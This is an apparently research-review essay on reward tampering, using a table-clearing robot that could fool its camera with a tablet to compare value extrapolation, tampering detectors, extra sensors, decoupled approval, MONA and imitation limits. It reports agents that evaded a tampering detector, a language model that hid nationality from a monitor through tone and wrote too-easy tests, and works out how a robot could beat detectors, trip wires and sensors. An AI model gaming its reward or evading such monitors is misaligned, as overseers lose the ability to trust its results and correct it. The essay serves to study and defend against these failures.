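To study the network, experimenters could first find the activity that accompanies "table cleared" in recordings. Next, they would play the robot a clip of the table being cleared on a tablet, with the real dirty plates still visible around its edges. Then they would cover the lens and clear the table while the robot listens. If the activity stays low during the clip and rises during the unseen clearing, it probably represents the table. The opposite pattern would suggest that it represents the footage.

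This would catch a crude mistake, but ARC's counterexample limits what passing the test could show. The experimenters set up the fake, so they know the plates are still there, and a reporter that had learned to predict what the experimenters believe would also give the right answer. It would go wrong only when they were fooled too, and they can't build a test case for that without knowing the answer. Evidence about what the activity connects to inside the network could help, because a prediction of somebody's opinion should depend on the parts that represent people. Byrnes reports no experiment of either kind.

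The argument for giving the AI a body is that a robot can act and see what follows. The picture on a tablet doesn't shift like a real room when the robot steps sideways, and a plate on the screen can't be picked up. A model that has to predict the results of such actions needs to represent screens and rooms differently, whereas a model trained only on recordings may not. Byrnes suggests that a body might be required, but gives no evidence that it would be enough. It isn't enough when the reward depends on frames. The physical arm that Luo and colleagues trained could touch the drawers, and it still learned to open the wrong one more often.

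A concept that passes both checks may still change. Byrnes expects that as an AI learns more, the associations that make up a concept such as "human flourishing" can stop going together, and that the AI will then somehow settle on which of them it cares about. His plan gives the designers no control over that choice. It also requires them to act after the AI has understood the concept but before it is able and willing to undermine their plans.

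## What if the videos fit more than one goal?

Byrnes's plan leaves the AI to decide what it values when only some of the associations that make up a concept apply. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman have tried to let designers influence that decision. In their approach, *value extrapolation*, the AI keeps several candidate rewards that fit its training data, so that it still has them all when it reaches a situation where they conflict.

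Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, describe the general skill as taking a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extending it safely to a wider one. This skill is a response to *model splintering*, in which the concepts behind a goal break down as the world, or the AI's model of it, changes. Some concepts have one clear successor, but temperature, Armstrong's example in his interview with Filan, has more than one. Physicists now define it through energy and entropy, while neuroscientists study what it is like to feel hot, and both ideas descend from remarks like "it's hot today". "Footage of somebody clearing a table" also splits into more than one concept once there is a tablet in the kitchen.

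An AI with two candidate goals can ask a person which one they meant. It can also act cautiously by choosing only plans that do reasonably well under both goals, or it can pursue both with diminishing returns on each.

Armstrong calls asking a stopgap for current systems and doesn't expect it to work in the end. He also thinks people worry too much about how to choose between goals. He told Filan that if an AI is undecided between happy people and videos of happy people, most of the problem is already solved, because the harder part is getting the intended goal onto the list. He gives 40 per cent odds that some formula defines wireheading clearly enough for designers to rule out such candidates. The formula would rest on the same idea of a narrow measurement as his definition of wireheading, so it might catch an AI that puts a tablet in front of a camera but miss one that fills the universe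 with videos.

### Acting only where the candidates agree

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out a cautious option for rewards that designers write by hand. Their robot treats the written reward $\tilde w$ as evidence about the intended reward $w^*$, and takes account of the environment $\tilde M$ that the designer had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

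Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a path $\xi$, such as how much grass it crosses. The expectation measures how well the robot's behaviour in that environment would score under the intended reward, and $\beta$ is the designer's assumed competence. If two rewards would have led to the same behaviour there, the robot should treat them as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down.

In one of their grid worlds, two sensors always agreed during training about which squares were targets. In the test, one sensor identified some squares as targets and the other identified them as grass. A robot that took its reward literally went to those squares, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

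The table-clearing robot could use the same rule in the 100-step job. One candidate goal rewards footage, and the other rewards real clearings. As before, there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that somebody clears the table unseen.

| Plan | Score if the goal is footage | Score if the goal is the table | Lower score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tables | 5.4 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Set up the tablet and play clips | 78.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |

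A robot that maximises the lower score clears tables, and one that maximises the average gets the tablet. The first, more cautious rule works here because clearing a real table in view of the camera scores well under both candidates. It becomes less useful as the number of candidates grows. If one candidate rewarded leaving the crockery alone, every plan would score badly under at least one candidate, and the robot might do nothing.

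### Sharing out a hundred units

Armstrong's preferred compromise lets the AI pursue every candidate goal, but each extra success counts for less and less. How well this protects people depends on the formula. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, and one unit makes either 1 happy person or 1,000 clips of happy people. If it spends $x$ units on people, it gets $x$ happy people and $1000(100-x)$ clips.

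| What the AI maximises | Units spent on people | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| $x+1000(100-x)$ | 0 | 100,000 |
| $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{1000(100-x)}$ | about 0.1 | about 99,900 |
| $\ln x+\ln\big(1000(100-x)\big)$ | 50 | 50,000 |

In the top row, every unit moved from people to clips gains 999 points, so the AI moves them all. Square roots have diminishing returns, but the best split still satisfies $100-x=1000x$, which leaves people almost nothing. With logarithms, $\ln(1000(100-x))$ equals $\ln 1000+\ln(100-x)$. The $\ln 1000$ term is constant, so how easily the AI can make clips no longer affects the choice.

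The even split also depends on whether the AI counts people who will be happy whatever it does. If it counts $B$ such people and maximises $\ln(B+x)+\ln(1000(100-x))$, the best choice is $x=(100-B)/2$. If $B$ is 100 or more, the AI spends everything on clips.

Armstrong called adding logarithms a placeholder. Filan asked him about someone who wants a high bank balance, where one candidate goal is a balance that is always high and the other is a balance that is high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, then low. Past that length, no balance satisfies both. Armstrong agreed that such combinations don't really work for strictly opposed goals, though he thought a real wish for the reversal would have shown in the person's behaviour. This difficulty doesn't arise for happy people and clips, because they compete for resources but aren't opposites.

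For the table-clearing robot, logarithms give a worse result than caution. The robot's best plan is to spend 20 steps setting up the tablet and divide the other 80 about equally between clearing tables and playing clips. The household then gets about 2.4 cleared tables instead of 6.

### How much weight does the intended goal get?

The even split treats the two candidates as equally likely. If the AI gives the candidate about people a probability $w$, it maximises

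$$w\ln x+(1-w)\ln(100-x)$$

and spends $100w$ units on people. A weight of one in a million gives them 0.0001 units, which isn't enough for one person. Weighted square roots would be far harsher, at about $10^{-13}$ units.

John Wentworth raised this problem in the comments on Armstrong's *Value extrapolation partially resolves symbol grounding*. He objected that the intended candidate would have exponentially small weight. Two familiar rules for weighing hypotheses show how that could happen. If the AI halves a candidate's weight for every extra bit in its description, 20 extra bits reduce it to about one in a million. Poor fit can do far more damage. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 clips labelled "happy" show miserable people smiling for the camera. A candidate about happiness that allows for random errors 1 per cent of the time gives those labels a probability of

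$$0.01^{100}\times 0.99^{9900}\approx 10^{-243}$$

while the candidate about videos fits every label. No imaginable stock of resources would turn a share that small into a happy person.

Quintin Pope replied that many variants of the intended candidate also count, which is a good answer to the problem of the 20 extra bits. When rewards are logarithmic, candidates that would spend resources the same way pool their weights, so 200,000 variants at one in a million each would secure 20 units for people. But rewards for videos have variants too, and the split depends on each side's total weight. The variants must also lead to the same spending in practice. "People who smile" and "people who have never been sad" sound close to happiness, but an AI could satisfy either description in ways that would horrify the designers.

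A variant can make up a factor of $10^{243}$ if it explains the false smiles, but not if it treats them as random errors. Including the fact that unhappy people often smile when somebody films them lengthens the candidate's description only once, however many clips there are.

Another commenter, Jon Garcia, proposed favouring explanations in which other agents' mental states cause the data. A smile could then be explained by happiness or by a wish to please the person filming, which would push the AI away from valuing videos. However, a mental state also causes the labels: the labeller's belief that somebody looks happy. Like the person who presses the button in Yudkowsky's strawberry example, the labeller is the last step before the label and so predicts it best. Garcia's rule would leave the AI to choose between making people happy and convincing labellers that they are.

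Designers could ignore the probabilities and give each candidate an equal share. An absurd candidate would then get as much as a sensible one, and with 1,000 candidates each would get 0.1 units. Wentworth's objection therefore still applies to an AI that weighs its candidates by simplicity and fit alone. Armstrong's compromise works only if the list is short and includes the right goal, and if something other than simplicity and fit gives that goal substantial weight.

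### Can a learner find both candidates?

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) has a useful measure of the difficulty, the spurious ratio. It is the proportion of the data on which a wrong hypothesis $h$ agrees with the right one, $h^*$:

$$r_D^h=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[h^*(x)=h(x)\big]$$

In a house without screens, "the footage shows somebody clearing a table" and "somebody is clearing a table" have a ratio of 1, so the labels cannot distinguish them.

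Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, get round this with unlabelled data. Their running example is a classifier trained on cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand, which could be recognising either the animal or the background. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers train one network with two outputs, called heads, and both heads must fit the labelled pictures.
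2. On unlabelled pictures from the new setting, such as cows in a desert, training pushes the two heads' answers towards statistical independence.
3. A person labels the few pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the researchers keep the head that gets more of them right.

The second step requires independence rather than disagreement because a head could always contradict the other while still using the same feature. When the correlation in the labelled data was complete, the method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On Waterbirds, a test in which a bird's background is a strong but imperfect clue to its type, the method raised accuracy on the hardest group by over 15 per cent. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tested a related method and found that models used only the simplest feature unless they were trained to disagree.

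Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and Gorman work, turned the captioned faces from the toy example into a public benchmark called HappyFaces. In the labelled images, the caption always matches the expression. The learner must produce one classifier for expressions and another for captions, using unlabelled images in which some captions and faces conflict. Better methods need fewer conflicting images. The company reported 92.5 per cent accuracy when a tenth of the unlabelled images conflicted, though mostly random behaviour can score 75 per cent. It found that the method of Lee, Yao and Finn worked best when about half of the unlabelled images conflicted.

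The company then tried an agent that acts, in the platform game CoinRun. The agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the right-hand end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, moved the coin to random places and gave no further rewards. Their algorithm looked at the first 50 steps of 50 such levels and produced two candidates, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

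| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right whatever happens | 55.50% |
| Trained in the usual way | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Pursues the candidate that a person picked from two images | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent picked up coins mostly in passing, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it. So one bit of human advice helped a lot. The comparison is not quite even, because the last agent also trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels and the ordinary agent didn't. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result harder to check. Averaging was safer here than it would be in the kitchen, because each candidate gives reward once per level, so neither can outweigh the other the way clips outweigh cleared tables.

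Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) continue this work in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They point out that most earlier research could rely on some labelled examples that broke the correlation, and that without such examples, the right way to generalise is fundamentally underspecified. They again respond by learning a set of concepts.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that methods of this type are highly sensitive to what the unlabelled data contain. Armstrong gave Filan an example with pictures of a handwritten digit above a second copy of the same digit. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but any curve in either digit could also be used to sort the pictures. If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, the useful split is between the top and bottom digits, but if they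 combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, a different split is useful.

In the kitchen example, if the unlabelled footage had many tablecloths and no tablets, the method would learn to separate cloths from plates, but not tables from screens. Even if the footage included tablets, both heads take only pictures as input, so one might learn "clearing, with no screen edge in view". That would pick out the right clips, but it wouldn't be a goal about the table.

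### Clips that carry the label "failure"

If designers know which goals the AI might confuse, they can add examples that distinguish them. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, note that more data from the same distribution won't stop a network from relying on a shortcut. They use pairs of examples that differ as little as possible but have different labels. Their training objective also uses each pair to orient the gradient of the network's decision function, which describes how its output responds to small changes in the input. Networks trained this way did better on data unlike their training set.

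To train the robot's reward model, the designers could film somebody clearing a table, then film a tablet playing that video in the same kitchen. They would label the original clip "success" and the copy "failure". The reward model doesn't need to be perfect, because in the 100-step job the robot no longer gains by using the tablet once clips of it score below about 0.07.

Contrast data may have a drawback. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on questions in which a misleading visual clue suggests the wrong answer, and tested them on types of clue they hadn't met. The more types the training set contained, the better both models did on new ones. But both got worse at ordinary questions. A reward model trained on many kinds of fake might likewise recognise new fakes but give honest work lower scores. If its average score for a table that was really cleared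 fell from 0.9 to 0.6, clearing tables would earn only 3.6, and the designers would have to get the tablet's score below 0.045.

A reward model can also find a shortcut that its designers didn't think to rule out. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes reward models that are meant to judge answers about images but learn to do so from the text alone. They score well on tests that resemble their training data and badly on others. The researchers exposed the shortcut by training and testing models with the images removed. This check is easy to run when the suspected shortcut is a separate input, but nobody can remove the scene from a video and keep the footage.

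Labels also don't help against a perfect fake. If the real table and the tablet produce identical frames, and the designers label equal numbers of them "success" and "failure", the reward model can do no better than score both at 0.5. Clearing tables then earns a reward of 3, and using the tablet earns 40.

### Looking for the errors before the agent does

Designers can't think of every fake, but they can have a computer search for footage that the reward model wrongly likes. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, do this before any agent uses the reward. They first train a generative model of the environment on records of random behaviour. The system then repeats a cycle:

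1. It synthesises imaginary behaviour to show to a user. Some of it gets the highest predicted reward, some gets the lowest, some is as unlike earlier examples as possible, and some makes several copies of the reward model disagree.
2. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. The reward model retrains on the new labels.

Behaviour with the highest predicted reward should expose false positives, which are bad or indifferent outcomes that the model takes for good ones. To find it, the system looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

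$$\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\tau}\hat R(s,a,s')+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau)$$

where $\hat R$ is the reward model and $p_\phi$ is the generative model's estimate of how likely the trajectory is. A large $\lambda$ keeps the examples realistic, and a small one lets the search wander further.

The main test was a navigation task on a small map with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite one. During training the agent started near the goal, so it rarely encountered the trap. In the final test it started near the trap. The synthetic queries lowered the false positive rate, and the finished reward model rarely classified a neutral or unsafe position as good. It classified 100 per cent of unsafe positions correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which were limited to queries about positions an agent had reached in training, failed to recognise any unsafe positions, and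 their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that a search can correct a reward model before an agent exploits it, though Reddy and colleagues chose the map to favour their method. Their user was also a program that applied the true reward, so it never made a mistake. A person looking at a synthetic clip of somebody clearing a table would probably label it "success", because that is what the clip shows. But the same frames would be a false positive if the camera were filming a tablet that was playing the video. For the person to catch the error, the query would have to show the room as well as the camera's view, and a generator trained only on camera footage can't draw the room.

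Choosing $\lambda$ is another difficulty. On the map, the method needed queries about positions unrealistic in training, while in a car-racing game it did best when every query was plausible under the generative model. Realistic queries about a house without screens won't include a tablet. Less realistic ones might, but they would be mixed with images no one could interpret.

### The clips that are left over

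An agent looking for reward does the same search as the designers, and it can continue after they stop. Suppose labelling has dealt with all but 1 in 1,000 of the fakes a robot might try. If the robot can test 1,000 of them in its own model, each with an independent chance of working, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that still scores well. With 5,000 tries, the chance is over 99 per cent. In both cases, the reward model would be 99.9 per cent accurate in a test on randomly chosen fakes.

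The robot may also have objects to use that the designers lacked. The designers searched only what their generator could draw and what they had thought to film. The household may later buy a projector or a mirror, or put up a poster, and the robot can combine these with objects already there. Retraining on each new trick helps only if somebody notices the trick and labels it correctly. The clips most likely to be missed are those that also fool the labeller, and a robot that maximises its score has no reason to avoid them.

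## Which sensors, checks and limits make substitution harder?

If designers can't anticipate every fake, they can leave the reward model unchanged and make its input harder to fake. The simplest addition is a detector that checks each clip before the reward model scores it.

### How good must the detector be?

In the 100-step job, the tablet earned 78.4 and clearing tables earned 5.4. Suppose the detector catches each fake clip with probability $d$. If a caught clip scores zero, clearing tables pays better when

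$$80\times 0.98\,(1-d) < 5.4$$

so $d$ must exceed about 93 per cent. If a caught clip costs the robot one point, the condition becomes

$$80\,\big[0.98\,(1-d)-d\big] < 5.4$$

and about 46 per cent is enough. The penalty has a price, because a false alarm then costs a point too. If the detector wrongly flags more than 47 per cent of real clearings, each one loses points on average, and the robot does better by standing still.

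Both thresholds assume that every clip has the same chance of failing each time the robot plays it, even if it has passed before. But most detectors would give the same result for the same clip every time. If 93 per cent of clips fail, the other 7 per cent always pass, and a robot trying different clips needs about 14 tries to find one that does. It can play that clip for the rest of the job and earn about 65 points, or about 52 if it loses a point for each failure. It can then use the same clip from the start of the next job.

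In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents against a tampering detector. The agents collected apples in a simulated room, where the distance between two blocks represented their feedback score, so an agent could change its score by pushing a block. The detector was a network trained on labelled examples of tampering. When tested on an agent it hadn't helped to train, it caught every episode in which tampering occurred. The researchers then penalised a new agent whenever the detector indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability passed 50 per cent. The new agent tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, compared with 78 per cent for agents without a detector. It had learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without triggering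 the detector.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that designers could instead use a detector to decide whether to release an agent. Training then doesn't reward the agent for evading the detector, but designers who keep replacing robots that fail with newly trained ones will eventually select one that passes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues propose trip wires, deliberate weak points that only a misbehaving agent would exploit. In the kitchen, this could be a tablet on the counter that shuts the robot down if the robot carries it to its camera. Amodei and colleagues warn that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and do something less obvious.

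### Can anyone tell generated video from real?

A robot with a video generator doesn't need to find existing footage. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 untrained viewers 36 short, silent clips, half of them real and half generated. The viewers could replay each clip as often as they liked, and they correctly judged whether it was real or generated 60 per cent of the time.

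Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, using 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises. Nine video generators continued these clips from their first frames, producing 16,056 videos. The table compares the viewers in the first test with the software in the second.

| Judge | Generated clips flagged | Real clips wrongly flagged |
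|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers | 43% of clips made from text, 79% of clips made from a still image | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52–55% | About a quarter |
| GPT-5.5 | 3–4% | Under 1% |
| Seven specialised detectors, on average | 4% from closed-source generators, 7% from open-source ones | 5%, by choice of setting |

None of these judges comes near 93 per cent. Gemini is above the 46 per cent mark on average, but its performance varied widely with the generator. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on real and generated clips, ranged from 54.3 per cent for one generator to 74.5 per cent for another. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

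A robot can choose which generator makes its clips. Suppose untrained viewers served as the detector, and the robot lost a point for every clip they flagged, real or fake. Over the job, the robot would lose about 47 points if it made clips from a still image, but earn about 10.3 if it made them from text. Clearing tables would earn only 1.3, because the viewers would mistake some real clips for fakes.

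In some settings, people are better than AI models at telling real videos from generated ones. In *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten people judged whether close-up videos of actions such as cutting food were real, and were right 87.5 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 71 per cent and GPT-5 about 56 per cent. Some models had been relying on the visible watermark on clips from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Removing it lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, and in one case from 95.4 to 53.4 per cent.

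The simplest trick is for the tablet to play a genuine recording of somebody clearing a table, which a detector of generated video would probably pass. The designers therefore need to detect the screen, but these three studies measured how well people and software recognise generated video. Filming a generated clip from a screen might also hide how it was made. When Liang, Ma and colleagues simulated what happens to clips as people share them on social media, the share of generated clips that fine-tuned detectors caught fell from 46.0 to 1.4 per cent.

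### Adding sensors

Africa and Ting conclude that designers of robust systems will probably need to verify that a model can't influence the channels they use to evaluate it. The robot's own camera can't meet that standard because the robot changes the footage whenever it moves. A ceiling camera or a scale under the table comes closer to meeting it.

The protection from extra sensors depends on how the designers combine the scores. Amodei and colleagues mention averaging them, taking the minimum and taking quantiles. Suppose the sensors are the robot's camera, a ceiling camera and a scale. If the designers average the scores, a robot that uses a tablet to fool only its own camera would earn 0.98 ÷ 3 per step, or about 26 over 80 steps, which is still far more than the 5.4 expected from clearing tables. If they take the minimum, the robot earns nothing from the tablet, but an honest clearing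 must satisfy all three sensors. If each sensor independently misses one real clearing in 20, the expected reward for clearing tables falls from 5.4 to about 4.6.

If the robot had an independent 10 per cent chance of fooling each sensor, it would have a 0.1 per cent chance of fooling all three. That is well below the 1.5 per cent that made the tablet worth trying. Amodei and colleagues note that multiple rewards are still vulnerable to behaviour that affects them all together. If the three sensors report over the same home network, a single break-in could let the robot replay old readings from all of them. A 2 per cent chance of a successful break-in would make the attempt worthwhile again.

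Physical checks, by contrast, work by slowing the robot down. To fool the scale as well as its own camera, the robot might put a bag of sand on the table and lift it off in time with each clip. In the 80 steps after set-up, this still earns more reward than clearing tables unless each fake takes more than about 14.5 steps. The check has to make a fake take longer than a real clearing, which takes 10 steps, because real clearings fail 4 times in 10 and the fake always works.

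Cryptographic signatures protect footage after the camera has recorded it. The camera uses a secret key to sign each recording and its timestamp. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that camera and that nobody has altered it since. This would stop the robot from feeding a stored file into the system as live footage. It wouldn't stop the robot from holding a tablet up to the camera, because the camera would sign an accurate recording of the screen.

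The table sets these measures against the four forms of substitution.

| Measure | Clip shown to the robot's camera | World filled with clips | Robot's clips in the training data | Staged events with real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for fakes | Blocks it until the robot finds a clip that passes | No effect | Blocks clips it recognises, if it screens the training data too | No effect |
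| Ceiling camera, taking the minimum score | Blocks it unless the robot fools both cameras | No effect | Helps if each clip needs matching footage from both | No effect |
| Scale under the table | Makes each fake slower | No effect | Helps if each clip needs a matching reading | No effect |
| Signed footage | No effect | No effect | Blocks files made on a computer, but not recordings of a tablet | No effect |

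None of these measures stops an AI from filling the world with videos or a robot from paying the neighbour, because neither action deceives a sensor.

### Feedback on an action the robot didn't take

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives feedback only on what it has just done. If that action corrupted the feedback, the agent never receives an honest score for it. Uesato and colleagues break this link with *decoupled approval*. A supervisor scores proposed actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent learns from proposals that it needn't have carried out:

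1. In state $s$, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out $a$ and only asks about $k$.
2. The supervisor gives $k$ an approval score, $\delta(s,k)$.
3. The agent receives $\delta(s,k)+c$, where $c$ is any corruption caused by the state that $a$ led to.
4. The update changes the probability of $k$ according to the score received.

Suppose the robot is equally likely to clear the table or set up the tablet. The supervisor gives clearing a score of 1 and the tablet 0, but setting up the tablet somehow adds 5 to whatever score arrives next. An ordinary learner would receive 1 after clearing and 5 after setting up the tablet, so it would learn to use the tablet. Under decoupled approval it receives these scores:

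| What the robot does | Score if it asks about clearing | Score if it asks about the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the table | 1 | 0 |
| Sets up the tablet | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Clearing comes out ahead by 1, the same margin as in the supervisor's honest scores. The corruption raises both averages equally because the question doesn't depend on the action. In the policy-gradient version, its contribution to the expected update is

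$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=0$$

since the second factor is always zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in the room with the apples and movable blocks. Each small apple was worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
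| Approval of its own actions, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of its own actions, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from a reward it can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the drop in tampering came from replacing rewards with approval. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by more than half with Q-learning, which trains an agent to estimate how good each action is, and by two thirds with policy gradients. The 6 per cent in the last row is probably accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. The supervisor was unrealistically good, because its scores came from a network trained on the true rewards.

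The guarantee requires the corruption to add the same amount whatever the agent asks about, and Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It could easily fail in the kitchen if the supervisor watches the room through the robot's camera and the tablet shows a bare table. "Clear the table" then looks pointless and "stand still" looks sensible, so the corruption adds more to one answer than to the other and doesn't cancel.

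The designers also can't use the reward model as the supervisor, because it scores footage and there is no footage of an action the robot hasn't taken. A video prediction model could generate some, but its prediction for the tablet would show somebody clearing a table, which the reward model could score highly, so somebody has to judge the proposed action itself.

### Approving steps instead of outcomes

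The agents that learned from approval without decoupling still tampered when they came across a block, but they didn't go out of their way to reach one. They had learned to maximise the approval for their next action and nothing beyond it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a method on this kind of short-sightedness. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An ordinary agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the reward expected to follow. A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

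$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step.

Setting up the tablet takes 20 steps, which an ordinary agent completes to get the 78.4 points that follow. Under MONA, those points don't affect how the robot learns to value the earlier steps. The robot's only possible reward for fetching the tablet is the overseer's approval, and an overseer who sees no use for a tablet in clearing a table won't approve, even without working out what the robot would have done with it. The overseer won't approve hiring the neighbour either, unless the robot can make it sound useful.

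Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three settings. The one closest to the kitchen is Camera Dropbox, a grid world where an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when a block goes in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera, then scored by pushing both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed only one block into the hole.

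The other two settings used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate tests.

In the other experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on them. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey it through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as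 possible without that information.

The approval must not depend on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried calculating approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the job and scoring its decision. The agent again learned to pass on nationality through tone. If a household approved of the robot's steps because similar steps had led to high-scoring footage, the robot could likewise learn to use the tablet again.

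MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. If somebody has already propped a tablet in front of the camera, pressing play earns 0.98 at once, so the robot needs no foresight to do it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for example by making a bad step sound promising.

MONA reduces performance because the overseer's understanding is limited. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took it for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. A MONA agent can outperform people, but it will rarely discover strategies whose value people can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues thought the loss in performance wasn't worth accepting for the systems of early 2025, and recommended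 better monitoring instead.

### Staying close to what people do

Approval requires somebody who can judge a proposal. Designers can instead limit how far the robot departs from the demonstrations, which only requires knowing how often people do something. The tightest limit is pure imitation. In the apple task, a cloned agent tampered in 8 per cent of episodes and earned 14.0, although its training data came through a channel it couldn't touch.

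A looser limit lets the robot improve on its clone but penalises it for departing from the clone's behaviour. Suppose, as before, that the clone sets up the tablet in one job out of 1,000. In one job out of ten, it copies people who carry everything on a tray, which takes half as long and so earns 10.8 instead of 5.4. In the rest, it carries one plate at a time. The two penalty columns below use the formula from the drawer experiment, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

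| Behaviour | Score | The clone | Weak penalty ($\beta=1$) | Strong penalty ($\beta=32$) | Best-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plate at a time | 5.4 | 89.9% | Almost 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Tray | 10.8 | 10% | Almost 0% | 11.5% | 99% |
| Tablet | 78.4 | 0.1% | Almost 100% | 1% | 1% |

A penalty strong enough to limit the robot to using the tablet in 1 per cent of jobs leaves it barely better than the people it copies. Using the tablet scores 73 points more than ordinary clearing, while using the tray scores only 5.4 more, so a penalty large enough to deter tablet use also removes almost all of the tray's benefit.

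The last column shows quantilisation, which Farquhar and colleagues mention as another way to avoid optimising a reward too hard. The robot considers the jobs its clone might do, keeps the best-scoring tenth and picks one at random, so it does any given job at most ten times as often as the clone would. This works much better than the penalty here, but only because people use trays often. If the clone used a tray as rarely as it used the tablet, the robot would use each in about 1 per cent of jobs.

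The limit also has to apply to whole jobs. Suppose the clone picks up the tablet in 5 per cent of jobs, then has a 10 per cent chance of leaning it against something in front of the camera, and then a 20 per cent chance of playing a video on it. Multiplied together, these give the one job in 1,000. If the robot may make each step up to ten times as likely, it can pick up the tablet in half of all jobs and then always carry out the other two steps.

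These limits depend on how common a behaviour is, regardless of whether it clears the table. A robot with four arms might clear the whole table in two steps. No person has ever done that, so a clone that copied people perfectly would give the plan zero probability, and neither the penalty nor quantilisation could raise that probability.
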